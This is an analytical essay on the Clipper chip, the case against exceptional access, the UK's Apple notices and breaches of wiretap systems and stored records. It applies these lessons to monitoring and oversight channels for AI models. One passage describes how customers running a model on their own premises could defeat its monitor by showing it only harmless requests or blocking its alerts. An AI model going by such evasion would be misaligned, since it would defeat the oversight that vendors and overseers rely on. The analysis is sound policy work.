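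The reply is convincing for telephone calls made on AT&T's device as sold. It is less convincing for email and stored files, where the government hoped to use the technology next and where a 42-minute delay may not matter. The reply also weakens the case for Clipper, because if people who wanted to avoid surveillance could easily do so, Clipper could catch only those who did not know about the access, forgot about it or did not care. That group might still have included enough criminals to make Clipper worthwhile, but the government published no estimate.

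### A secret cipher in expensive hardware

NIST received 298 comments from companies and individuals on the proposed standard, and nearly all opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected 225 of them, so the total reflects an organised campaign as well as independent opinion. More than 200 commenters objected to the secret cipher, which outsiders could not examine for weaknesses or backdoors.

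The NSA kept Skipjack secret because anyone with the published design could have built a device that used the strong cipher and left out the escrow. The cipher also had to be in tamper-resistant hardware, because users can copy and change software. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to extract the chip's secrets, which a foreign government could have afforded.

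The hardware was also expensive. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, and the finished telephone device cost more than $1,000. Meanwhile, software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no cost. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a hidden way in. But the flaw Blaze found was in the rules for checking the LEAF. He could find it without knowing how the cipher worked because the NSA had lent him a device that he could test freely. An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch that the Clipper chip itself had not gone through that kind of testing. No one has shown that the experts were wrong about the cipher, but users also needed evidence about the rest of the system.

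Many critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the police could open. Podesta conceded that some would buy other products, or encrypt their calls twice, but expected most people to choose Clipper because it would be convenient and widely available. About 200 commenters wanted a guarantee that the government would not later ban other encryption. The administration replied that it would not propose such a law.

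### How the programme ended

Few people bought the telephones. AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with the chip, and the government was the only major customer. Most of the units it bought stayed in storage, unopened, for more than ten years.

By 1996 Clipper was defunct. Officials tried to revive the idea as "key recovery", which Abelson, Anderson and colleagues criticised in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and around the end of the decade the government relaxed the export rules so ordinary products could use strong encryption without a special licence. The government did not formally withdraw NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) until October 2015.

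Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that the chip would have failed anyway because the key database was too attractive a target and the hardware too expensive. In 2011, he noted that police had encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps the year before, and that it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. This suggests that the fears of 1993 were exaggerated for that period, but it is weak evidence about later years, when popular messaging apps began to encrypt conversations by default.

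### Clipper and a monitor on the customer's premises

Blaze traced the weakness to the police's absence from the call. The police depended on chips that other people owned, and could do little if someone used a chip in an unexpected way once it was in use.

This problem arises when the model and its monitor run on the customer's premises, because the customer's administrators control what enters and leaves the monitor. They could show it only harmless requests or block its alerts. A vendor that receives a monthly report with no alerts can check the report's format and signature, much as the receiving chip could check the LEAF, but it can't tell whether the monitor examined all the traffic. A stronger signature would not help, just as a longer checksum would not have stopped Frankel and Yung's method. Sealed hardware might help if the model could run only together with its monitor. A vendor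 that runs the model on its own servers avoids the problem, because every request reaches its detector and the customer has no device to tamper with.

Clipper was designed to monitor the device's owner, who had reason to defeat it. A bank guarding against stolen logins has no reason to defeat its own monitor, so Clipper's history is mainly evidence against relying on a customer-run monitor to catch the customer's own management.

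Clipper also differed legally from a vendor's oversight channel. The US government offered Clipper and used export law to make the alternatives less attractive. A vendor's oversight channel is a term in the contract for its own product, and a customer who dislikes it can look for another vendor or run an open-weight model. The contract can also give the vendor remedies, such as withholding the next update, that the police lacked against the owner of a Clipper telephone.

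Clipper was more restrained in that investigators needed legal authority for a particular wiretap and the cooperation of two agencies before they could decrypt anything. A vendor's detector examines every customer's requests without prior suspicion or court approval. Customers can now avoid such a detector by changing vendors, but they would lose much of that choice if a government made monitoring a condition for selling or exporting frontier models. The arrangement would then be considerably more like Clipper.

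## The expert case against exceptional access

Exceptional access is a built-in way for an authorised third party to read a communication. A 1996 study by the US National Academies introduced the term to stress that such access lies outside the intended bounds of the original transaction. Two reports set out the technical case against it. Eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Matt Blaze, published the first in 1997 in response to the key-recovery plans that followed Clipper. The same eleven and four others wrote the second, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after the FBI director and the British prime minister renewed the demand for such access.

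Both groups started from what governments wanted from access and asked what any system would need to provide it. They had little choice in 2015, because officials had published no design. This approach exposes problems that many designs share, but it cannot rule out a design that meets a more modest demand.

### Recovering one's own data

Companies sometimes lose encryption keys, and officials in the 1990s argued that one recovery system could serve both business and the police. Abelson and colleagues replied in 1997 that the two needs barely overlap. A company wants to recover stored files that it cannot recreate. It does not need the key to a telephone call, because if that key fails, the phones can set up a new one. The company can usually wait until the next morning for a recovered key, the supervisor often knows the employee who is asking, and nobody has to hide the recovery from the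 key's owner.

The US government wanted keys to live communications as well as stored files. Its rules required recovery agents, the organisations holding the keys, to answer requests within two hours at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge. The researchers considered this secrecy especially harmful because owners have the most reason to notice misuse of their keys.

By 2015 many companies kept copies of the encryption keys to their employees' laptops. A fraud investigator who wanted a London trader's files could have the police serve a decryption notice on the chief executive of the trader's bank. Abelson and colleagues accepted that this arrangement works tolerably well within one company or a well-regulated industry in one country.

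A record of AI use that a bank keeps under its own keys resembles this kind of business recovery. The bank decides who may open the record and when to delete it, and it would normally know if an investigator asked for it. But the bank may be keeping the record only because the vendor requires it, and a detector may search it continuously, whereas a company recovers lost files only occasionally. Business recovery also assumes that the owner is honest.

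### Forward secrecy

In an older method of encryption, the sender's device encrypts each message with a new session key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Anyone may have the public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt the session key. A spy who records the encrypted traffic for ten years and then steals the private key can read all of it.

Forward secrecy prevents this. The two devices agree on a new session key for each conversation and delete it afterwards. They can do so without sending the key to each other, using a method that Whitfield Diffie, an author of both reports, published with Martin Hellman in 1976. Here is an example with very small numbers, in which everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23:

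1. The first device secretly picks 6. It raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
2. The second device secretly picks 15. It raises 5 to the 15th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 19.
3. The first device raises 19 to the 6th power, and the second raises 8 to the 15th. After dividing by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which becomes the session key.

An eavesdropper sees only 5, 23, 8 and 19. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the secrets from what the eavesdropper sees. Once the devices have deleted 6, 15 and 2, a thief who breaks into either one cannot recover the key. Long-term keys only prove each party's identity. The thief can read conversations from the break-in until someone discovers it, but not earlier ones.

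Key recovery would undo this protection. In the most common proposal, each device would also encrypt a copy of the session key with the public key of a recovery agent. Whoever obtained the agent's private key could open every recorded conversation. Abelson and colleagues concluded that all known methods of third-party escrow were incompatible with forward secrecy. They added that the further back the police need to look, the more data is at risk, so a need to look back one year puts a year of data at risk.

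Escrow also creates a risk of forgery. Modern systems often use the same session key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who receives the key can write false messages in the sender's name. Using separate keys would double the computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

Zero data retention (ZDR) gives an AI customer a benefit similar to that of forward secrecy, since a thief cannot steal deleted requests. But the customer must trust the vendor to delete them, whereas under forward secrecy each party's own device deletes the keys.

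### Access within two hours

Security engineers protect their most valuable keys by making them slow to use. They may keep a key on an offline machine locked in a safe, so that a remote attacker cannot reach it. They may also split the key among several holders, as Clipper's designers did.

A two-hour deadline makes both precautions impractical. Abelson and colleagues explained in 1997 that, in that time, an agent has to identify the officer, verify the court order, match it to the right user and data, check its dates, recover the key, send it securely and record what happened. The United States then had more than 17,000 law-enforcement agencies. If each made one request a week, about 100 would arrive every hour, day and night. Agents could not realistically open a safe for each request, so they would have to keep the keys on connected machines.

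Splitting the keys would still require a fast way to bring the parts together. Attackers could target the system that assembled them, or the complete key once the police had it. The deadline would also leave a clerk who doubted a request little time to check with the court. If officers proved their identity with digital signatures, anyone who stole one officer's signing key could use it to request many other keys.

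This argument is much weaker when investigators can wait. A police laboratory can keep a seized phone for weeks, which is why some later proposals concentrated on phones. For AI models, the argument's strength depends on how the text is used. A detector that searches stored requests around the clock needs a key service that is always available. A person reviewing an alert may be able to wait until two of the customer's officers approve, so the customer could protect that access with keys that take longer to obtain.

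### The seven objections

The two reports and the wider debate contain seven main objections to built-in access.

| Objection | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated target | Access on demand requires a key or store that opens many people's data. Such a prize attracts attackers, and no keeper can exclude every thief or dishonest employee. | One failure can expose everyone at once. |
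| Added complexity | Every new feature can interact with others to create flaws. Access must work across many products, agencies and countries. | The system will probably contain flaws that its designers did not foresee. |
| Keeping what should be deleted | Nobody can steal data that no longer exists. Access to past communications requires someone to keep the text or the keys. | Past communications remain exposed for as long as someone keeps them. |
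| Compelled access | Governments can order a company to use the abilities it has. A global company answers to many governments. | An ability built for one authority becomes available to others. |
| Widening scope | A mechanism built to find one kind of content can often find others. Changing the rules for its use is easier than building it. | Access built for the gravest cases tends to spread to lesser ones. |
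| Evasion by substitution | Products without built-in access remain available. People with the most to hide have the most reason to switch. | Access exposes ordinary users more than serious criminals. |
| Secrecy that prevents testing | Outsiders find flaws and abuses that insiders miss. Covert access limits what outsiders can examine. | Flaws and abuses last longer. |

The first three rest on engineering. In 1997 the researchers counted more than 800 encryption products and expected 100 million internet users by 2000. They pointed out that even the National Security Agency (NSA), perhaps the world's most advanced cryptographic organisation, had produced a flawed escrow system, which they attributed to the difficulty of the problem rather than incompetence. A year later, Abelson and colleagues wrote in a new edition that their essential finding remained "substantively unchallenged". That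 was their own assessment, but several breaches support it.

The objections about compelled access and widening scope are political. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. For example, if people in China use a British company's messaging app, must the company give the Chinese police access? Engineering cannot settle which governments deserve access. The paper raises widening scope mainly through questions, such as whether the rules would cover medical sensors and farm machinery, and how a design could allow covert surveillance of a few suspects without allowing it for everyone. It does not show that access always spreads. That claim is a prediction about institutions, so the evidence for it has to come from their history.

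The substitution and secrecy objections depend partly on technical facts and partly on what people and governments choose to do. Whether unmonitored products exist is a technical and commercial matter, but how many criminals would switch to them depends on their habits. Engineers need to test the system, but governments choose how much testing to allow. Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time even in public designs. Researchers published the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to prove their identities, in 1978, and nobody found a flaw in its public-key version until 1995. A government could meet part of the secrecy objection by publishing its design, but an owner who never learns of the access still cannot report its misuse.

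### The case for access

A judge can authorise the police to search a suspect's home, parcel or car. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the British government's argument that the same should apply online. With strong encryption, a company's engineers can make a valid warrant impossible to carry out, although no voter or judge has approved that result. In 2015 the British prime minister, David Cameron, said the country should not allow a means of communication that it could not read even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary.

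The harm can be serious because records of who contacted whom may help to find a suspect but cannot replace the content when the content is itself the crime, as with images of child abuse. In 2014, FBI director James Comey argued that planning for lawful access while designing a product would be safer than improvising it later. Supporters also note that technology companies already guard keys whose theft would be disastrous, such as those that approve software updates for hundreds of millions of phones. They argue that if society accepts that risk for updates, it could accept a similar risk to catch murderers.

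Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone could provide exceptional access at an acceptable risk, though they did not dispute the value of lawful searches. A flaw in an access system can affect all its users, whereas a warrant to search one house does not weaken the locks on others. They also recalled a 1992 FBI warning that, within three years, at most 40 percent of wiretaps might be intelligible. This did not happen, and police surveillance improved.

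The failed forecast, like Blaze's count of wiretaps, is weak evidence about later years. But the authorities have measured the more recent problem badly. In 2018 The Washington Post reported that the FBI had counted many phones more than once when it claimed to be locked out of nearly 7,800 in a year. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

### Four attempts to move the debate forward

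In February 2018 a National Academies committee published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, which set out eight questions for judging any proposal. They cover how well the proposal would work at the scale and speed investigators wanted, its effects on security, civil liberties and commerce, its cost, its consistency with existing law, its international effects, and its oversight. The committee did not recommend for or against access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the committee had concentrated on how to provide access instead of whether to provide it. The report also doesn't specify how much weight each question should get, so two people could give the same answers and still disagree. But a government that answered the questions would have to describe a specific system, which *Keys Under Doormats* had asked for in 2015.

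In 2019, a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, and Princeton University published *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward*. The group's members included former security officials and Susan Landau, a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*. They set aside live communications and suggested concentrating on phones in police custody. This makes mass surveillance much harder, because the police need the physical phone, and nobody has to keep copies of old session keys, because the data is already on the phone. The group endorsed no particular design.

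The main reply is that someone must still keep, for years, the means to open a very large number of phones. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues had already asked how a manufacturer could recognise thousands of police agencies around the world, or know that an agency had seized a phone lawfully. Requiring the police to send phones to the manufacturer would only move the risk there.

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed one such design in 2018:

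1. The manufacturer puts a public key in each phone and keeps the matching private key in a secure vault.
2. The phone encrypts its own passcode with the public key and stores the result.
3. Police with a warrant make the phone display the encrypted passcode and send it to the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer decrypts the passcode in the vault and returns it.
5. When the police use it, the phone permanently stops accepting changes. They can read the evidence but not alter it, and the owner can see that someone has opened the phone.

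Ozzie argued that manufacturers could guard the vault as they already guard their update keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green replied that staff might have to use the vault thousands of times a day, which would give thieves and dishonest employees many more opportunities. Eran Tromer, another cryptographer, found that a criminal could trick the police by building a fake phone that displayed the encrypted passcode of a victim's phone. The police would seize the fake, obtain the passcode and type it in, and the fake would transmit it to the criminal. Ozzie's scheme partly meets the secrecy objection because the owner can see that someone has used the access, but the vault is still a concentrated target.

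Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discussed access to live communications in November 2018. They observed that a messaging company usually runs the directory that phones use to find the keys of a chat's members. The company could add an investigator to the chat and suppress the usual notice. The chat would remain encrypted, and nobody would need a master key or a store of old session keys. According to Martin, the two officials also expected the details of any access scheme to become public, but did not think this would make criminals switch services.

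In 2019 a coalition of companies, civil-society groups and security experts answered the proposal in an open letter. They argued that encryption protects a conversation only if people know who is taking part, and that the proposal would have the company mislead them about it. Software that can hide one member can hide others, so a hacker, an employee or another government might use the same feature. The proposal avoids the stored keys of escrow by letting the company secretly add members to its users' chats.

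### The UK's orders to Apple

In January 2025 the British government used a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to order Apple to be able to provide access to encrypted backups. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to carry out later warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, and the company may not reveal it without the government's permission.

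The dispute concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and can decrypt them. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of their data only on their own devices. The Washington Post revealed the order in February 2025, reporting that it covered users worldwide. Later that month Apple began to withdraw Advanced Data Protection from the UK, and it soon challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate claim that the group brought in March with two individuals and Liberty, another campaign group.

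In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a second notice in September, covering only British users. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, dates that notice to July. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought another in July 2026.

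On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security, but Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected that argument in their judgment. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides, they inferred that the government had itself authorised press briefings, and anyone interested in the subject already knew about the notice. Keenan and Basri write that no court had confirmed such an order against the government's wishes before.

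The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a report on a community news site, Apple questions whether the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether this notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government replies that Apple has helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". As of 21 November, new users in the UK still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline.

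The case strengthens the objection about compelled access. The notice shows that a government can order a company to keep or regain the ability to read customers' data, although companies have often assumed that they cannot be forced to hand over what they cannot read. An AI vendor may therefore remain unable to see a customer's data only as long as the law allows, and a secrecy rule like Britain's could prevent the vendor from telling the customer if that changed. No public ruling has decided whether the British power extends to AI vendors.

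The case also shows how secrecy hampers outside scrutiny. US Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The case does not test the engineering objections, because outsiders don't know what access system, if any, the government asked for.

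### When the provider can already read the data

Most of the encryption debate assumes that the provider cannot read any user data. Three of the objections are weaker when a vendor hosts its own AI model, because that vendor can read user data.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) warns that exceptional access creates a new path to readable text, which gives attackers a concentrated target. On a vendor's servers, that path already exists. A detector that checks a request and keeps only a score adds little for a thief to steal, but a month of stored conversations adds a great deal. The complexity objection is also weaker here, since a classifier beside the model is far simpler than a worldwide system of recovery agents. It regains force if the vendor, a cloud company and the customer must all exchange keys and alerts. Compelled access is harder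 for a hosted AI vendor to resist than for an encrypted messaging company, which can truthfully tell a court that it cannot read its users' messages, because a court could order the AI vendor to start saving requests. If the vendor already stores requests, the court can also demand past ones.

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their analysis also applied to rapid police access to readable data, such as data held by a social network, because intruders could exploit the same access. That warning applies to any feature that lets a vendor's staff search customers' conversations.

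The other four objections do not depend on whether the provider can read the data. A bank benefits from deletion even if the vendor briefly saw the text. A vendor can retrain a detector built for cyberattacks to look for something else, attackers can move to open-weight models, and outsiders cannot test a detector they are not allowed to examine.

However, the word "exceptional" fits AI monitoring less well. If the contract describes the detector and the customer accepts it, the monitoring is part of the original transaction. Secret access ordered by a government, or a use the contract does not mention, would still be exceptional.

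A model on the customer's isolated network is closer to the situation the two reports addressed. The vendor cannot read requests there, so an oversight channel would create a new path out of the network, and all seven objections apply unchanged.

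## Access systems and stored records that reached other hands

The argument against built-in access rests partly on predictions about theft, misuse and legal compulsion, which can now be partly tested against several incidents. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote that state actors and others had exploited weaknesses related to telephone companies' wiretapping duties in "a small but troubling number of cases". The best-documented case is from Greece.

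### Wiretaps without warrants in Athens

In 2004 and 2005, someone tapped about 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone Greece network. The victims included the prime minister, several other ministers, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The intruders had used an interception function in the network's own equipment.

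The Swedish company Ericsson made Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls. Its lawful interception system had two parts. Software inside the switch copied a call and sent the copy to the police, and a separate management program let staff enter each authorised wiretap. Both parts kept a list of wiretaps, so an auditor who compared the lists would notice one that nobody had authorised. Vodafone received the copying software in an upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the management program, so it had a working wiretap function and no second list to check it against.

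In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed about 6,500 lines of their own code on three switches. The code started wiretaps directly, sent copies of calls to mobile phones the intruders had registered, and apparently hid itself from the commands technicians used to list running programs. It went unnoticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated it and accidentally blocked some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to explain the failures, and in March Ericsson reported the rogue software.

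Vodafone removed the software within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. A server upgrade later erased access logs, and Vodafone destroyed visitors' books under its normal retention policy. By mid-2007 a Greek regulator had fined Vodafone €76 million, but nobody had established who was responsible.

The case shows that intruders can use a lawful interception function to spy on the officials it serves. It is weaker evidence against a well-run system, because Vodafone lacked the program that would have exposed the wiretaps. But software that could falsify a switch's own listings might also have falsified an audit on the same machine, so Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer. An AI vendor could repeat Vodafone's mistake if it gave a customer a detector that can export conversations but had not yet installed the log that records each export.

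### Lists of people under surveillance

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its systems. The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) reported, citing current and former US officials, that the hackers had reached a database with years of information about surveillance targets. The database included court orders for surveillance, some possibly concerning suspected Chinese agents with Gmail accounts. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* credits the story to The Washington Post. The hackers were apparently trying to find out which Chinese agents the United States had discovered, but it was unclear how much they learned.

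The incident shows that a record of surveillance can be valuable even without the messages. These reports do not indicate that the hackers got in through Google's arrangements for answering court orders.

The FBI had a similar breach in 2026. On 17 February it began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that stores records of whom surveillance targets communicate with, but not what they say. The system also held personal information about people under investigation, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders got in through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese connection, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm.

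A vendor's collection of alerts could become a list of this kind. Although an alert with only a category and a severity reveals little about one conversation, a foreign intelligence service that obtained a year of alerts from a defence ministry might learn which subjects the ministry's staff work on, and when.

### Salt Typhoon and the US carriers

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In autumn 2024, news organisations revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into US carriers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the group breached at least nine carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump,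 then a presidential candidate.

In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that US investigators had requested under court orders.

Accounts differ on how important the wiretap systems were. The privacy group EPIC says the hack succeeded by exploiting the system CALEA required. In December 2024, officials told reporters that the wiretap system was "one of several targets" and that earlier stories had wrongly described it as the hackers' focus, according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. Nextgov/FCW reports that investigators concluded the group had breached systems that support lawful interception. But as of January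 2025, the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or the specific systems they targeted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025).

On this evidence, Salt Typhoon reached some lawful-intercept systems and took information connected with court orders. Public evidence does not support EPIC's stronger claim that the hackers entered through those systems. Carriers without them would still have held call records and carried unencrypted calls and texts, so removing the wiretap function would not have made the networks safe. The case supports the concentrated-target objection because the systems attracted capable spies, but it does not establish how much the wiretap function added to the damage.

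Afterwards, officials advised relying less on the carriers. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), published on 18 December, urged senior officials and politicians to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications" and to assume that others could intercept or manipulate anything sent from their mobile devices. Two weeks earlier, officials still could not say that the hackers were out of the networks. According to EPIC, the FBI also recommended encrypted messaging to the general public, although its directors had long warned that encryption obstructed investigations. Customers of a hosted AI model do not have this option, because the model has to process readable text.

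Secrecy may have made the carriers' problems worse. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, and the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. He may be right, but former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness described in the report, in a signalling system called SS7, for early reconnaissance but not to enter the networks.

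### Microsoft's signing key and Okta's support files

Suppliers can also expose customers through systems unrelated to wiretaps. When someone signs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that later requests carry as proof of identity. The service signs each token with a secret key, and its servers accept any token with a valid signature. A thief who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

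In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations, affecting more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, linked the group to the Chinese state in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw made the key work on business accounts too, so it could open almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but, nine months later, still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

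This key was an ordinary part of a sign-in system, not something Microsoft kept so that staff or investigators could read email, so its theft is only indirect evidence about oversight channels. The theft still weakens the argument that companies could guard access keys as they guard their other critical keys. But the Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. A customer-managed key would probably not have stopped this kind of attack, because the service would have used it to decrypt the mail for what looked like a legitimate user.

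In autumn 2023, an intruder broke into the customer support system of Okta, which runs sign-in systems for other companies. Customers had sent Okta recordings of their browser traffic to help diagnose faults, and some recordings contained session tokens that still worked. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reports that the intruder gained access to files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October and used stolen tokens to take over sessions at five of them. The intruder used the password of an account with access to support cases. An Okta employee had saved that password in a personal Google account, which was the most likely source of the leak. In late November, Okta added that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users (Krebs on Security, 2023).

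Okta's support files resemble a vendor's queue of flagged conversations. In both cases, customers' material sits in a secondary system for a good reason, and staff need to open it to do their work. A vendor can protect its main service well and still leak conversations from the system its reviewers use.

### Courts and ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep its records or hand them over, so outsiders can obtain them without breaking in. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion and covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. Sidney Stein, the district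 judge in charge of the case, rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect those who used its programming interface under zero data retention (ZDR), because it kept no logs of their requests and answers. The order did affect interface customers without a ZDR agreement. It also exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, even though OpenAI stores those conversations. That exemption was based on what the publishers needed for their case, and another lawsuit could cover business records. Neither exemption settled whether a court could order a vendor to start logging a ZDR customer's traffic.

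OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, except for logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case.

The publishers had also asked to examine 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations instead. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that identified users. Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. He distinguished the conversations from secretly recorded telephone calls because users had voluntarily given them to OpenAI.

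The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had already kept them as part of its ordinary storage, so they were available to a court without that order. The publishers' lawyers had to keep the sample confidential, so the disclosure was much narrower than a theft. Still, most people whose conversations were in it had no part in the dispute and no practical way to object. Business customers run a similar risk if their vendor stores their requests, and a confidentiality clause cannot prevent disclosure that a court orders.

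### Privilege in United States v. Heppner

Storage terms can also affect whether a conversation is legally confidential. In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a former company chairman, with fraud. After learning that he was under investigation, Heppner had used Claude to prepare documents about his possible defence. He did this without instructions from his lawyers, but later shared the documents with them. FBI agents took the documents when they searched his home.

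Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, so the conversations were not communications between lawyer and client. Heppner also could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because the privacy policy he had accepted allowed Anthropic to collect conversations, train models on them and disclose them to the authorities. Rakoff found that the separate protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work. He wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have functioned like an expert assisting them.

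The government did not obtain these documents from Anthropic, but Anthropic's right to keep and disclose conversations was one reason the user's own copies lost protection. A law firm that relies on privilege therefore has reason to check what a vendor is allowed to do with the firm's text, even if the vendor never reads it.

Heppner used Claude on consumer terms. A business contract that forbids training and limits disclosure would give a lawyer a better argument. The ruling did not decide whether automated monitoring or occasional human review would defeat that argument. Other courts are free to disagree with the ruling. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that using it did not disclose the material to an opponent.

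### How logs helped the victims

These incidents also offer support to vendors that want to store records, because victims often discovered intruders by examining logs. The State Department found the Microsoft intrusion before Microsoft did, using a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search a log of access to its mailboxes. The department had that log only because it paid for a more expensive licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs by default at no extra charge.

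In Greece, investigators used old snapshots of the switches' memory to list the tapped numbers and work out who had called whom. Other switch records went back only five days, because Vodafone used the storage space for billing data. Steven Bellovin, a co-author of both expert reports on exceptional access, concluded from the case in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that logging is important, and observed that the useful logs may not have been made for security. In August 2025, after further Chinese intrusions, CISA and its partners also advised centralised logging.

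Investigators can miss evidence that is in their own logs. Okta's logs recorded the intruder's downloads, but for 14 days its investigators looked at a different type of entry. Two customers, 1Password and BeyondTrust, had reported suspicious activity by 2 October, and BeyondTrust later supplied the network address that led Okta to the right entries. Customers alerted the vendor in both the Microsoft and Okta cases, which is a good reason to give customers their own logs.

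These logs recorded activity, such as who opened a mailbox or which phones exchanged calls. The State Department did not need a second copy of its emails to detect that an intruder was reading them, and the Greek snapshots contained no conversations. The incidents therefore support logging every access to stored text more than storing the text itself. Misuse of an AI model is harder to detect, because activity patterns may reveal a stolen login, but other misuse appears only in what the user asks. Activity logs also need protection, as the Google and FBI breaches show.

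### Why the failure rate is unknown

A defender of built-in access can reply that these failures are few among systems that work every day, and that judging every technology by its worst incidents would also rule out email. Police use wiretaps routinely, probably in most cases without any intruder listening. Many of the same weaknesses, including stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, also affect systems with no access function.

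The reply has some merit, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, because neither the number of compromises nor the number of systems at risk is public. Spies try to avoid discovery. The Athens wiretaps were discovered because of a faulty update, and the State Department found the Microsoft intrusion with a log that many customers did not have. Governments and companies may also choose not to disclose what they discover.

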